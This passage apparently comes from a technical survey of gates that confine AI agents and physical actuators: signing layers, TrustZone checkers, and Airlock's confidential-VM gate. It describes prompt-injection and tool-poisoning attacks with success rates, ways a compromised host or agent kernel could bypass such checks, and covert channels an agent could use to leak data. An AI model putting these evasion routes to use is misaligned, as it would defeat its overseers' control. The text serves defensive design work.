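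2. Session: each conversation gets an encrypted token containing the user's exact request, a limit on the number of signatures and an expiry. The system records the request before the agent reads any outside material, so hidden instructions cannot rewrite it later.
3. Fixed rules: a scope ceiling lists the tools the agent may use and the types of argument it may give them. An operator who knows exactly what the agent should sign can also register a hash of it, and the system then refuses anything else.
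4. Judgement: a small language model compares the user's request with the pending operation. It receives details such as the file name and size but not the document's text, which could contain instructions aimed at the model.

The keystore is the fifth layer. If the operator has not registered a hash, or the agent has fetched material from the web, a person must approve the request before it reaches the keystore.

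Some attacks hid instructions in the documents the agent read, and others used tool poisoning, in which a malicious server describes a tool in a way that redirects the agent. The researchers ran the attacks mainly on a software emulation of a keystore, but their integration tests also passed on a real TPM.

| Attack | Defence that stopped it, or was meant to | Success without the defence | Success with it |
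|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, 144 trials over three models | Registered hash; no key file to steal | 18.1% | 0% |
| Tool poisoning with no registered hash, 30 trials on each of two models | Human approval | 86.7% and 100% | 0% on both |
| Tool poisoning, substitute document with an unrelated name, 30 trials on each of two models | Language model judge alone | 90.0% on both | 0% on both |
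| Tool poisoning, substitute document with a plausible name, 30 trials on each of two models | Language model judge alone | 76.7% and 73.3% | 80.0% and 66.7% |

In part of the first test, with only the keystore switched on, 22.2% of 72 attempts to substitute a document still succeeded, because the agent could request a signature without ever having the key.

The judge model blocked a substitute file called "appendix_b.txt" when the user had asked for "contract.txt". When the substitute was called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the judge blocked none of 60 attempts. Sambrook and Sovio therefore treat the judge as a way to reduce the number of questions people have to answer. Their guarantee depends on the registered hash or, without one, on human approval.

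Neither test measured whether people would notice a substitution. In the attack trials, nobody answered the approval requests, so each one timed out and counted as a refusal. In the corresponding test of legitimate work, the software approved the request automatically. The 0% result for human approval shows that the system stopped and waited for approval. That is necessary but not enough, because Bybit's system also waited for three people to approve, and the theft still happened.

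Sambrook and Sovio explicitly leave a compromised operating system kernel out of their threat model. The checking layers run in a Python program on the host, and that program holds the connection to the keystore. An attacker with full control of the host could take over the connection and skip every check. The paper describes a milder version of this problem, in which ordinary tools such as Git can reach the keystore without passing through the checks. Operators must therefore give those tools a separate key.

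### Identity services for agents

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader security layer beneath the software that runs agents. The layer would give each agent a cryptographic identity tied to its builder, its code and whoever authorized it, and would track the agent's actions down to individual requests to the operating system. It relies on the host's ordinary kernel to enforce its decisions about those requests, so an attacker who controls that kernel can override them.

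*Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (Barros, 2025) proposes moving agents' keys off the host and into mobile phone operators' data centres. The operators would keep the keys using the technology behind eSIMs, the built-in chips that identify phones to a network. When a service challenges an agent to prove its identity, the agent forwards the challenge to the operator, which checks its access rules and has a secure module compute the response. The design is conceptual, and the phone industry's current standards do not cover software agents.

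A compromised host could still request responses in the agent's name. But the operator could limit the rate of requests or cut the agent off, and the attacker could not change those controls from the host. Proving the agent's identity also does not authorize a particular command. If the pump accepted any command from an agent that had answered a challenge, the attacker would need only one response to start sending false commands.

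### Checking the command again at the point of effect

*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a gate that approves one exact action and checks it again just before release. An issuer reviews the action and signs a command-bound token, called a pass. When the action is due, an adapter works out what the action is from the outgoing request, not from the description on the pass. The gate compares this result with the pass and checks the expiry and any quota. It then uses a single database transaction to mark the pass as used, update the quota and record the admission, so a crash cannot leave only some of these steps done.

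Wang tested this with 4,800 file uploads to Microsoft's Azure cloud, comparing passes prepared in advance with approvals requested at the last moment. With 32 uploads allowed at once, 95% of the final checks finished within 9.8 ms with a prepared pass and within 334 ms without one. But the average time from preparation to verified upload rose from 484 to 2,013 ms, because prepared actions waited in batches. Preparing passes could help the pump with a scheduled dose, whose details are known hours ahead, but not with a dose that responds to a sudden change in the water.

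Wang acknowledges that a signature does not help if another component can replace the outgoing bytes after the check. The adapter has to keep the request unchanged until it leaves, but an attacker who controls the host can alter it before then. In the test system, the service that performed the upload also relied on the client to report that the gate had admitted the action. The service checked that the client's receipt matched the pass, but anyone with the service's access credential could have fabricated the receipt. Wang therefore describes the interface as suitable only for a trusted client.

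Sangam Das, an independent inventor, has written a series of drafts on "execution finality" that address how approved commands can be replaced. *Breaking the Apple-Siri EU DMA Deadlock Without Sacrificing Privacy or Security* (Das, 2026) gives the example of a phone whose secure chip approves a message to Alice. The operating system then changes the recipient before passing the message on. The chip's approval is only advisory unless the component that sends the message also checks it. Das calls that component the finality sink, which is the first point at which an action can have an outside effect. It checks the approval against the real operation and refuses any mismatch.

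A companion draft, *Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), applies the same check to an agent's tool calls and uses up the authority once the check succeeds. *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality* (2026) adds that a good attestation report on a program does not authorize the individual operations the program later requests. For example, a correctly loaded issuer can still request 20 mL/min.

These are individual submissions to the IETF, which has not endorsed them. Unlike the OAuth draft by Kasselman and colleagues, they have no working group's support. They expire after six months unless their author renews them. They contain no independently validated measurements. A later revision, *Execution-Finality AI Interoperability* (Das, 2026), mentions a reference implementation in a test environment and warns that its behaviour in production may differ.

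The principle is sound, but its value against a compromised host depends on where the final check runs. Das says platforms could introduce the design gradually without new hardware. But if the finality sink is a program or driver under the same operating system, an attacker who controls the host can alter it. Das accepts that stronger assurance may require new hardware to cover every path to an outside effect. A gate in separate hardware directly in front of the pump's motor would meet that requirement if the motor had no other input.

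Bybit already had a final check that ran outside the signers' computers and Safe's servers, but it did not prevent the theft. The smart contract verified the signatures against the exact transaction before acting. This protects a command from changes after approval. If an attacker changes the command before the signers approve it, their signatures are valid for the changed command, and the check passes.

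### Trusted displays, second approvers and limits inside the keystore

A trusted display is a screen that the keystore controls directly, usually with a button for approval. The host can send the keystore a false command, but it cannot change what the screen shows. Rivas and colleagues say that a hardware wallet with a readable display can mitigate even a full compromise of the signer's computer.

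The display has to show something a person can understand. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what one hardware wallet would have shown Bybit's signers. It would have listed the transaction's fields, with the most important part as a long string of digits. One field showed that the transaction would let outside code run with the powers of Bybit's wallet. A careful reader could have noticed this, but Bybit had legitimately approved a similar-looking transaction on 14 January. An actuation command such as "Pump 3, run, 2.0 mL/min" is much easier to check.

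Two weaknesses remain when an AI system issues the commands. People cannot read every command from an agent that issues several a minute, and Sambrook and Sovio warn that frequent requests lead operators to approve without looking. A compromised host can also falsify the reasons for a command. If it shows the operator false readings that indicate the water is contaminated, the operator may read "20 mL/min" correctly on the trusted display and approve it.

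A second approver helps only if the attacker cannot deceive both in the same way. Bybit's signers all relied on Safe's website, so one altered script misled them all. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that wallets with several signers are not secure if an attacker can deceive the signers. An independent second approver needs a different machine and, preferably, different software to interpret the command and a separate source of information about the pump.

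The second approver can be a program. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service checking transactions against fixed policies might have prevented the theft. To do so, the service would have needed to hold one of the required keys, so that no transaction could go ahead without its signature. The attackers sent the signed transaction to the blockchain themselves, and the contract would accept it from anyone, so a service that only watched Bybit's own procedures could have raised an alarm but not stopped the transaction. For the pump, the gate would require two signatures, one from the issuer and one from a policy service on another machine. An attacker would then have to compromise both hosts or get the dose past the policy service's checks.

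Limits enforced inside the keystore work even if nobody notices a false command. The keystore could refuse to sign any rate above 3 mL/min, and an attacker who controls the host could not override the refusal. Sambrook and Sovio's system has a signature quota (15 per session in their tests), and ZeroGate has budgets, but both keep the counts in software on the host, where an attacker with full control can reset them.

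Moving the limits into the keystore is harder than moving the key. A keystore that receives only a hash of the dosing command cannot read the rate, so it needs the full command and code to interpret it. Some HSMs can run such code, but a basic smart card or TPM cannot. The keystore must also store its running totals internally and accept new limits only from a source other than the host. A daily limit also requires a trustworthy clock, since an attacker who could advance the date would get a new allowance. All this code becomes part of the trusted computing base.

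Rivas and colleagues suggest a related change for Bybit, a simpler smart contract that could only transfer funds and could not run arbitrary outside code. The attackers' transaction could not have replaced such a contract's program. They could still have tried to change a transfer's destination, but the signers' devices could have displayed that address in readable form, and a list of permitted destinations would have blocked the transfer.

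An attacker can still use everything a limit allows. If the keystore permits 3 mL/min and half a litre a day, a compromised issuer can deliver all of that at the worst possible time. An engineer therefore has to set the limit at an amount the water supply can tolerate even if the issuer is hostile.

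## Checking motor commands inside the same chip with SCATE

Many Arm chips in robots and industrial devices include TrustZone, whose secure world can enforce limits like the keystore's. The secure world runs on the same processor as Linux, so it needs no separate security module, and on a suitable chip it can take sole control of the motor. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (Hasan and Mohan, 2023) presents SCATE (selective checking and trusted execution), which uses the secure world to inspect motor commands before they take effect. Hasan and Mohan had explored the same idea in *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019).

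Hasan and Mohan demonstrated the problem on a small rover that follows a line on the floor. The maker's software sent any speed to the wheels without checking it, so the rover stalled when they planted code that switched off a motor mid-run. For SCATE, they assume an attacker who can tamper with the control software by any route, including malicious code from a supplier, but cannot touch the hardware. They criticize some earlier attack detectors for being vulnerable once the host operating system is compromised, so it is fair to hold SCATE to the same standard.

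### From the controller to the wheel

Suppose the rover's controller, an ordinary Linux program, wants to set the left wheel's speed to 85 on the motor's own scale.

1. The controller issues the command.
2. SCATE makes a secure monitor call, a processor instruction that leaves Linux and enters a small program called the secure monitor. The monitor saves Linux's state and starts the secure world.
3. A checker runs there on OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone. It looks at the rover's current state and finds the commands that the designer's policy allows in that state. A speed must lie between 70 and 100, for example, and a rover that has drifted left of the line may only steer right.
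4. If the command passes, it goes to the motor board over I2C, a simple two-wire connection. If it fails, SCATE blocks it.

The checker tests the content of a command but not who issued it, so an attacker inside Linux can choose any speed from 70 to 100 and make any turn the policy allows at that moment.

A token check like the dosing pump's would remove that freedom. The secure world would keep the issuer's public key and the last accepted counter in its own memory, and verify each token before applying the policy. But an attacker in Linux could request signatures just as the rover's controller does, so the issuer would have to run on another machine. That is awkward because the controller sets new speeds five times a second.

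As a compromise, a distant issuer can sign a range, such as speeds of 70 to 80 for the next ten seconds, and let the local controller choose within it.

### Four machines and a 200 ms deadline

Hasan and Mohan ran SCATE on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. Each switch into the secure world and back took about 66 ms. The rover's controller has to finish each cycle within 200 ms, but it needed 261 ms when SCATE checked all four of its commands. Almost all of that time was spent on the switches rather than on comparing commands with the policy. SCATE therefore checks two of the four commands in each cycle, chosen at random.

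They tested four machines, with 1,000 trials on each. The last column compares SCATE's processor load with the load when every command is checked.

| Machine | Time limit per cycle | Commands checked | Attack | Detection delay in cycles (mean; 99th percentile) | Processor load saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground rover | 200 ms | 2 of 4 | Excessive speed on one wheel | 1; 3 | 37.58% |
| Drone flight controller | 200 ms | 2 of 5 | Wrong signal to one propeller | 2; 8 | 47.32% |
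| Robotic arm | 250 ms | 2 of 4 | Wrong angle, so the arm fails to return | 3; 12 | 30.48% |
| Syringe pump | 300 ms | 3 of 7 | More fluid than permitted | 2; 8 | 42.87% |

All four machines missed their deadlines when SCATE checked everything and met them when it checked a subset. Despite savings of 30.48% to 47.32%, the machines still used 1.5 to 3.2 times as much processor time with SCATE as they did with no checks.

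Hasan and Mohan treat the choice of commands as a game in which the attacker knows the designer's strategy. The designer gives each command a weight for its importance. Where the checks catch only some of the forged commands, the designer's reward λ and cost ζ are

λ = W(checked) / W(checked ∪ forged)

ζ = W(forged) / W(checked ∪ forged)

where W adds up the weights. A solver then finds the probabilities that give the designer the highest reward against an attacker who makes the most damaging choice. The reward is a rough measure of security, because it also counts checks on commands that nobody forged. If all weights are equal and SCATE checks commands 2 and 3 while the attacker forges 1 and 2, the reward is 2/3, although SCATE caught only half of the forgeries.

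Four commands make six possible pairs, and each command appears in three of them. If SCATE picks every pair equally often, a forged command escapes a given cycle with probability 1/2. The chance of escaping n cycles in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, which falls below one in a thousand after ten cycles, or two seconds on the rover. On average, one forged command gets through before SCATE catches the next, which matches the rover's mean delay of one cycle. SCATE also checked two of the arm's four commands per cycle but took three cycles on average to catch a forgery, so something besides the selection rate must have affected that result.

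Random checks can deter an attacker who has something to lose from being caught, but the implementation only blocks the command it catches and raises no alarm. An attacker who forges the same command in every cycle can therefore get about half of the forgeries through for as long as the attack lasts. Hasan and Mohan acknowledge this brute-force attack and mention alarms and substitute commands as possible responses.

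The SCATE paper argues that physical inertia gives SCATE time to react. In its simulation, an attacker switched off a drone's propellers, SCATE detected the attack within eight cycles, and the drone lost a little height but did not crash. Late detection is a bigger problem with a syringe pump, because an extra dose cannot be taken back once it has entered a patient. Limiting the total dose also requires an accurate count, and a checker that inspects only three of seven commands can miss some pushes of the syringe.

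SCATE does not provide complete mediation, because the commands it does not select never enter the secure world. The program selects commands before it switches worlds, so an attacker who controls Linux can change the selection to exclude every forged command. Hasan and Mohan suggest a tamper-proof hardware source of random numbers, but that would not help if Linux still decided how to use the numbers.

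They also propose collecting several commands and switching worlds once for the whole batch. By their figures, this could let the rover check all four commands in well under 200 ms. The first command in each batch would have to wait for the last, but the designer would no longer need to leave it to chance which commands are checked.

### CyFence and faster switches

*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) checks the controller of a car's anti-lock brakes every 5 ms. It uses a microcontroller, a small chip without Linux, on which entering and leaving the secure world took 12 µs in total. The Raspberry Pi's 66 ms is more than 5,000 times as long. Hasan and Mohan attribute much of their delay to the software layers in Linux and OP-TEE. They also measured 2 ms on a simulated chip with the same type of processor core as CyFence's, but Arm's simulator is not meant to reproduce a real chip's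 timing exactly. The delay that forced SCATE to check at random therefore came mainly from its platform and is not inherent in TrustZone.

The brake controller tries to keep the wheel's slip, a measure of how much it is skidding, at a target of 0.12. CyFence calculates how far the slip may be from the target at time t:

bounds(t) = target ± e^(−ωξt)

Here, ω and ξ describe how quickly and smoothly a healthy controller settles. The permitted band narrows over time, and leaving it indicates tampering. The secure world stores the parameters for the calculation and can give control of the brakes to a second, simpler controller. The check and the switches together add 27 µs to each 5 ms cycle if the program looks up the exponential in a table, and 502 µs if it calculates it. Longari and colleagues call both delays negligible, though the longer one takes up a tenth of the cycle.

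They simulated a car braking from 126 km/h to 18 km/h, the speed at which anti-lock brakes switch off. It normally needed 62.87 m.

| Target slip set by the attacker | Distance without CyFence | Time to detection | Distance with CyFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.63 m | 0.88 s | 63.56 m |
| 0.5 | 71.87 m | 0.29 s | 64.20 m |
| 0.9 | 90.68 m | 0.18 s | 63.87 m |

With CyFence active, the middle attack did more harm than the most extreme one because it took longer to detect. A careful attacker would look for changes that do the most damage before they leave the permitted band. In these tests, the false settings were already affecting the brakes when CyFence detected them. A credential gate would have acted earlier, but CyFence can detect harm from a command with a valid signature.

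### Access to the motor's registers

A program controls a device by writing numbers to special memory addresses called the device's registers. On the rover, these registers belong to the I2C controller, which turns each write into a message to the motor board. If Linux can write to these registers, an attacker who controls Linux can send the motor a different speed without disabling the checker.

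TrustZone can prevent this by labelling every access to memory or a device as secure or non-secure. *MyTEE* (Han and Jang, 2023) describes the hardware that acts on these labels. The TrustZone Address Space Controller and the TrustZone Memory Adapter reserve regions of memory for the secure world, and the TrustZone Protection Controller assigns each device to one world or the other. If software assigns the I2C controller to the secure world at start-up, the hardware rejects writes from Linux, and every motor command must go through the secure world.

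This assignment also moves any sensor on the same I2C connection out of Linux's reach, so the secure world needs software to read that sensor. The designer must also restrict direct memory access, which lets devices copy data without the processor. Otherwise, an attacker could program such a device to overwrite the checker.

The commands that SCATE leaves unchecked go straight from Linux to the motor board, so SCATE cannot have assigned the motor exclusively to the secure world. The test computer could not have enforced such an assignment anyway. Han and Jang list its chip, the Broadcom BCM2837, as having a secure processor mode but none of the three components that protect memory and devices. OP-TEE's *Raspberry Pi 3* page warns that the port "IS NOT SECURE!" and is only for education and prototyping. Trusted Firmware-A supplies the start-up code, and its *Raspberry Pi 3* page says that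 both worlds can access all the memory in use.

An attacker who controls Linux on this board can therefore rewrite the checker. A token check would have the same weakness, because the attacker could replace the issuer's public key. Hasan and Mohan call their implementation a proof of concept and say it can move to other hardware. Their timings are useful evidence of how much time the checks add. Their security tests used known attacks that the checker had rules to catch, so they do not show whether SCATE would survive a compromised host.

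A chip maker may include TrustZone's processor mode and leave out the rest. According to Han and Jang, several MediaTek and Samsung chips for cheap phones lack all three protective components, so a robot builder cannot assume a chip has them because its data sheet lists TrustZone. MyTEE offers a substitute for such chips, in which a very small hypervisor hides the secure world's memory from Linux and inspects requests for direct memory access. Han and Jang ran it on the Raspberry Pi 3 and protected a TPM, a display and a keyboard, but not a motor. MyTEE relies on Linux and the start-up software being intact when the machine boots.

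### When Linux stops calling the checker

On a chip that reserves the motor for the secure world, an attacker in Linux can still block every command by not making the secure monitor call. Many motor boards hold the last speed they received, so a rover may keep driving after commands stop. CyFence includes a deadline check that starts the recovery procedure if the controller's output does not arrive in time. This check needs a timer that wakes the secure world without relying on Linux.

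Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) designed *RT-TEE* around this problem, for drones and other machines with strict deadlines. The hardware must provide isolation that covers every device, a secure timer that can interrupt Linux, and a clock that software cannot change. The secure world controls when Linux runs and takes the processor back when the timer fires. Linux can still schedule its own programs, but only within the time it receives, so its large and complicated scheduler stays outside the trusted computing base.

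RT-TEE also controls access to devices. One monitor checks the address and parameters of each access, and another stops an untrusted program from occupying a shared device for too long. Moving whole drivers into the secure world would add a lot of code to the trusted computing base, so RT-TEE instead records the messages a driver sends to its device in advance and replays them. This suits a motor that needs only a few kinds of message.

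In a later test, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demo*, gave an attacker control of the ordinary operating system on a simulated drone. The attacker halved the processor's speed without forging any command. The position-tracking software then fell behind, and with standard OP-TEE the drone strayed more than 3 m from its course, enough to hit machinery. RT-TEE refused the change of speed while critical tasks were running, and the error stayed small. The test used recorded flight data, so it shows the effect on navigation but not on a drone in the air. It also shows that reserving the motor for the secure world but leaving the processor's clock to Linux still gives an attacker a way to cause a crash.

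RT-TEE guarantees that the secure world gets processor time and access to its devices, but a badly written controller inside it could still issue harmful commands. CyFence checks whether the machine is behaving properly but does not by itself give the secure world RT-TEE's control over scheduling. A gate for a moving robot would need both, plus a token check if it has to establish who issued a command.

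Later systems have made this approach easier to use. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) runs time-critical programs in the secure world and lets them request services such as networking and file storage from Linux without waiting for an answer. If Linux stops responding, the programs continue with a few drivers of their own. On the test drone, Linux could send high-level goals to the flight controller, but the protected software kept the drone stable if those goals never arrived. An AI planner could run in Linux and send goals in the same way, with no direct access to the motors. Throughput was at most 3% lower than with ordinary programs.

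*FC-TEE* (Lu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average overhead of 2.7% for another protected flight controller. FOSDEM's *Keeping safety-critical programs alive when Linux isn’t able to* describes a scheduler for urgent tasks inside OP-TEE. But Habeeb and Chen had difficulty identifying real products that rely on TEEs to keep critical programs running. Manufacturers mostly seem to use TEEs for secure start-up and cryptography.

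### False sensor readings

SCATE's policy depends on the rover's state, so a false state can make a bad command look correct. If the line sensor's readings reach the checker through Linux, an attacker can falsely report that the rover has drifted left, and a correctly working checker would then approve a command to steer right, off the line.

CyFence reduces this risk by having the secure world receive the sensor readings before the controller does. But Longari and colleagues trust data that arrives over the car's internal network. An attacker who can send false wheel speeds on that network could make the check give a wrong result without breaking into the secure world. To prevent this, each sensor would have to connect directly to the secure world or authenticate its readings.

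A fixed limit, such as the pump's ceiling of 3 mL/min, avoids the problem because it does not depend on sensors.

### Flaws in the secure world's own software

The secure world also runs software with bugs, and attackers have broken into it many times. A common weakness is in trusted applications, the small programs that serve requests from Linux. If one of them mishandles a malformed request, an attacker may be able to run code inside the secure world. A token check would add to this risk because it has to read data the attacker supplies.

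Such flaws are more serious because the trusted operating system, such as OP-TEE, usually has far more privilege than it needs. *ReZone* (2022) explains that this operating system can reach all the memory of both worlds. Attackers have taken it over by chaining several flaws, which gave them control of Linux, every trusted application and the secure monitor. On a phone, a bug in an unrelated payment or video application could therefore defeat a motor gate in the same secure world. A robot builder can reduce this risk by leaving such applications out.

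Other attacks exploit hardware that the two worlds share. Researchers have used Linux's control over the processor's clock to cause errors in secure-world calculations, and they have recovered secrets by observing how secure programs affect shared caches. These attacks can work even if the secure world's software has no bugs.

Designers have since found ways to limit the damage. *ReZone* uses hardware already present on some commercial chips to divide the secure world into compartments and restrict the trusted operating system. Since version 8.4, the Arm architecture has also supported a hypervisor mode inside the secure world, which can separate the programs running there from one another. Arm's newer confidential virtual machines move some protected workloads out of TrustZone.

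Detecting a successful break-in is still difficult. Mao and Chang (2025) point out in *PDRIMA* that most existing defences check software at start-up or watch the ordinary operating system, so an attacker who enters the secure world after start-up can remain there unnoticed. They propose measuring the trusted operating system and its applications repeatedly at runtime. An operator could use these measurements to detect a change to the gate, but a motor can still act on a forged command between measurements.

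## Airlock, a gate in its own confidential virtual machine

A gate that handles an AI agent's web requests and files needs its own operating system, with networking and storage. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, Imperial College London and Microsoft, November 2026) provides one by running the agent and the gate in separate confidential virtual machines on the same computer. The agent's machine cannot use a network card or disk independently, so its connections and file accesses have to go through the gate's machine.

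The gate and the agent need separate machines because an attack could come from either the host or the agent. If the gate ran directly on the host, as the Unfireable Safety Kernel does, an attacker who controlled the host could alter it. If the gate and the agent shared one confidential virtual machine, the host could not alter the gate, but the agent could by taking over that machine's kernel.

For its gate, Airlock adapts OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents under network and file rules. OpenShell's supervisor checks the agent's network requests and adds the credentials to them. Airlock puts this supervisor in the gate's confidential virtual machine.

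### Realms and the firmware that separates them

Airlock uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which adds two worlds to TrustZone's normal and secure worlds. The realm world contains confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. The root world contains the firmware that switches the processor between worlds. The chip labels every 4 KB block of memory with the world that owns it and checks the label when software tries to access it. The host's operating system and hypervisor run in the normal world and cannot read realm memory. The secure world cannot read it either, so a flaw in a TrustZone payment application would not expose a gate in a realm.

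A firmware program called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), not these labels, separates one realm from another by controlling the tables that map each realm's memory. The host still allocates memory and decides when each realm runs, but the RMM checks the host's requests.

The standard RMM never lets two realms share protected memory, so they can exchange data only through memory the host can also read. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) changed the firmware to allow protected sharing between realms that have attested each other. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) then added policies in a system called MICA. Each realm gives the RMM a list of the realms it may communicate with and the memory it may share. The RMM opens a channel only if both lists agree, and neither realm can change its list afterwards.

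In Airlock, the agent's list contains only the gate's machine. Once the RMM accepts the lists, it removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host and refuses to add more. The agent's machine then has only two virtual devices, one for network sockets and one for files, and the gate's machine serves both through the shared protected memory.

The two machines also need to notify each other when a message is waiting. The host would normally deliver these notifications, so Airlock adds a firmware call that delivers them directly.

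### One outbound request

Suppose an agent that manages a water supply orders disinfectant through a supplier's web service.

1. The agent tries to open a connection to the supplier. OpenShell's broker, a small process in the agent's machine, intercepts the call. The agent has only a fake API key, which it puts in its request.
2. The broker passes the request to the virtual socket device, which places it in the shared protected memory. The firmware notifies the gate's machine.
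3. The supervisor checks the destination and the HTTP method (the type of web request) against the user's network policy. A request to an unlisted site fails here.
4. The gate's machine records the connection and sends the record to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service outside the computer that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. It holds the connection until the ledger returns a signed receipt.
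5. The gate's machine opens the connection through its own network card. The supervisor replaces the fake key with the real one, sends the request and relays the reply.

The real key never enters the agent's machine unless the supplier sends it back. Some services repeat parts of a request in their replies, which could let the agent read the key. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest using credentials tied to a private key, because an agent that saw such a credential could do less with it.

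File requests follow a similar route, but the gate serves them without waiting for the ledger. The agent's entire file system sits behind the gate, and a policy engine there checks each request. The gate combines the reads and writes of each open file into one record to keep the log manageable.

### Attempts to open another path

An attacker who controls the agent's kernel can stop the broker, invent requests and write anything into the shared memory. The supervisor doesn't trust the broker, so an invented request still has to pass the same network policy. The attacker cannot connect to other programs in the gate's machine, because the gate opens every connection between the two machines. The attacker also cannot create a new channel, because the RMM does not accept a different list.

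The file rules are less strict against this attacker. Each file request names the account that made it, but the agent's kernel supplies that name. The user's restrictions apply to the agent's account, while rules built into the gate's machine apply to the administrator's account. A compromised kernel could label its requests as the administrator's and get whatever access the built-in rules allow, but no more.

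A compromised host cannot read or change the shared memory, and the RMM rejects any false notification it sends. The host could start a modified copy of the agent's machine that never gives the RMM a list, and connect it to the network. But the gate's list identifies the agent's machine by a hash of its initial state, which includes the list that machine is supposed to submit. The copy's hash would not match, so the RMM would not connect it to the gate, leaving it with network access but none of the user's credentials.

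That separation of network access from credentials matters because the host often has its own network connection. It can contact the disinfectant supplier at any time, but it can't log in as the user.

### What attestation proves

The attestation report for the gate's machine identifies its software and the paired agent's machine. It confirms that only those two machines share the protected memory and that the agent's machine shares none with the host. Al Sadi and colleagues point out that agents generate and run new code after they start, so a hash of an agent's initial software reveals little about its later behaviour. The permitted channels cannot change, so a report on them remains informative.

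The gate also puts this report at the start of its log and ties it to the log's signing key and the machine's current boot. A supplier could use the log to check that an order came from an agent confined by a known gate under a known policy. The supplier would need to know the correct hashes in advance and confirm that the report was fresh.

The report does not show that the agent is honest, and it cannot rule out flaws in the gate's software or a later break-in. A break-in is a substantial risk because the gate's trusted computing base includes a full Linux kernel, the supervisor, and about 8,800 lines of code that the researchers wrote for it, and much of this software has to process data from a hostile agent.

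The RMM is closer to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to verify. One version had about 29,000 lines of code before it was extended. MICA added 3,723 lines to a later version, and Airlock's notifications added another 629. Neither paper reports a formal proof of the extended firmware, although MICA includes a formal model of its policy language. An error in the code that separates realms could give the agent access to the gate's memory.

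An attacker who takes over the gate's machine gains its credentials and control of its policy. As with the safety kernel's log, entries already stored outside the machine remain reliable, but later ones may be false. The gate sends file records to the ledger every two seconds by default, so the attacker can erase only the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and name lookups. The attacker can't erase the record of a new HTTPS connection this way, because each connection has to wait for its receipt.

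### A prototype without the chip

Abdollahi and colleagues had no commercial processor with CCA to test on, so they checked that the functions worked in QEMU, an emulator that reproduces CCA's behaviour but not its speed. They estimated speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small computer whose chip lacks CCA's memory checks. Software on the board imitated the realm world, so the board could not enforce the isolation, and the timings exclude any delay from the real memory checks. They support their security claims by analysing the design, not by attacking the prototype.

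| Measurement | Comparison system | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Notification and reply between two virtual machines, median | 38.5 µs, delivered by the host | 9.9 µs, delivered by firmware |
| 64-byte message and reply, median | 35.3 µs within one virtual machine | 30.9 µs |
| 256 KB message and reply, median | 171.8 µs within one virtual machine | 374.5 µs |
| Socket throughput | Two processes in one virtual machine | 51–70% lower |
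| Direct 4 KB file writes | Direct access to the disk | 13% lower throughput, 14% higher latency |
| 4 KB file writes, each forced to disk | Direct access to the disk | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the latency |
| Complete agent task, mean | 85.7 s with OpenShell in one virtual machine | 91.4 s without the ledger, 95.0 s with it |

Short messages travelled quickly, but large transfers slowed down. File reads were close to normal. Direct reads of 1 MB blocks lost 3–6% of their throughput, and reads from the agent's own memory cache were within 1% of the comparison.

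The last row averages six runs of each of 12 tasks, which included image processing and web research. Waiting for the language model took more than 70% of the total time, which limited the effect of Airlock's delays. The agent's local processing time rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 s per task. On average, a task opened 14.6 new HTTPS connections, and the ledger delayed each by 259 ms.

Processors with CCA are becoming available. Microsoft says its Cobalt 200 server processor implements CCA, and Microsoft (2026) announced an early preview of virtual machines that run on it. Airlock would also need its modified firmware on such a machine, and cloud customers normally cannot install that firmware.

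### Stated exclusions

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude several kinds of attack from Airlock's guarantees:

- Physical attacks, along with flaws in the processor or its firmware.
- Denial of service. The host decides when both machines run and can pause either one.
- Misuse of permitted services. If the policy allows orders from the supplier, the gate will pass an order for far too much disinfectant.
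- Some covert channels. The agent's machine still contacts the host when it uses certain emulated device registers, and an agent cooperating with a hostile host could encode information in those contacts or their timing. Shared processor caches offer another route. The agent could leak data in these ways but not the credentials, which it does not have.
- Rollback of stored data. CCA protects memory but not the disk, so a hostile host could restore an old copy.

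The researchers tried to close the last gap with ShieldFS, a file system that encrypts the disk and registers each new state with an outside service. ShieldFS slowed direct reads of 1 MB blocks from 112 to 14 MB/s in the comparison system, and Airlock's speed was similar. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the test board's lack of encryption hardware and expect a much smaller one on current Arm processors.

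### Versions for AMD and Intel

Airlock depends on protected memory that two virtual machines can share. Abdollahi and colleagues explain in *CAEC* that AMD's SEV-SNP hardware assigns each protected page to one virtual machine and checks the owner at each access. A second machine therefore can't use the page unless AMD changes the hardware.

Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), seems to have no such hardware limit. But the TDX Module, Intel's counterpart to the RMM, prevents a protected page from being mapped into two virtual machines. Intel would have to relax that rule and provide a separate encryption key for each shared region. Arm's design was easier to adapt because the RMM enforces the separation between realms in firmware, and researchers can modify an open-source version of it.

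AMD and Intel processors can already divide one confidential virtual machine into layers with different privilege levels. A designer could put the gate in the most privileged layer and the agent below it, although the two would then share a virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues also suggest moving the gate to a network card with its own processor, an approach Nvidia promotes under the name Sentry. Such a card could keep the policy and credentials away from both the agent and the host, provided the agent had no other connection.

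### Tracekit Box, with the gate on the host

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a gate that also controls every exit from an agent's virtual machine but trusts the host. The system, from October 2026, runs each job in a micro-VM, a virtual machine with very few devices and no network card. The agent can communicate only through channels served by a program on the host. A separate host process, the signer, decides whether to allow each command started from outside, each network connection and each changed file, and signs a record of each decision.

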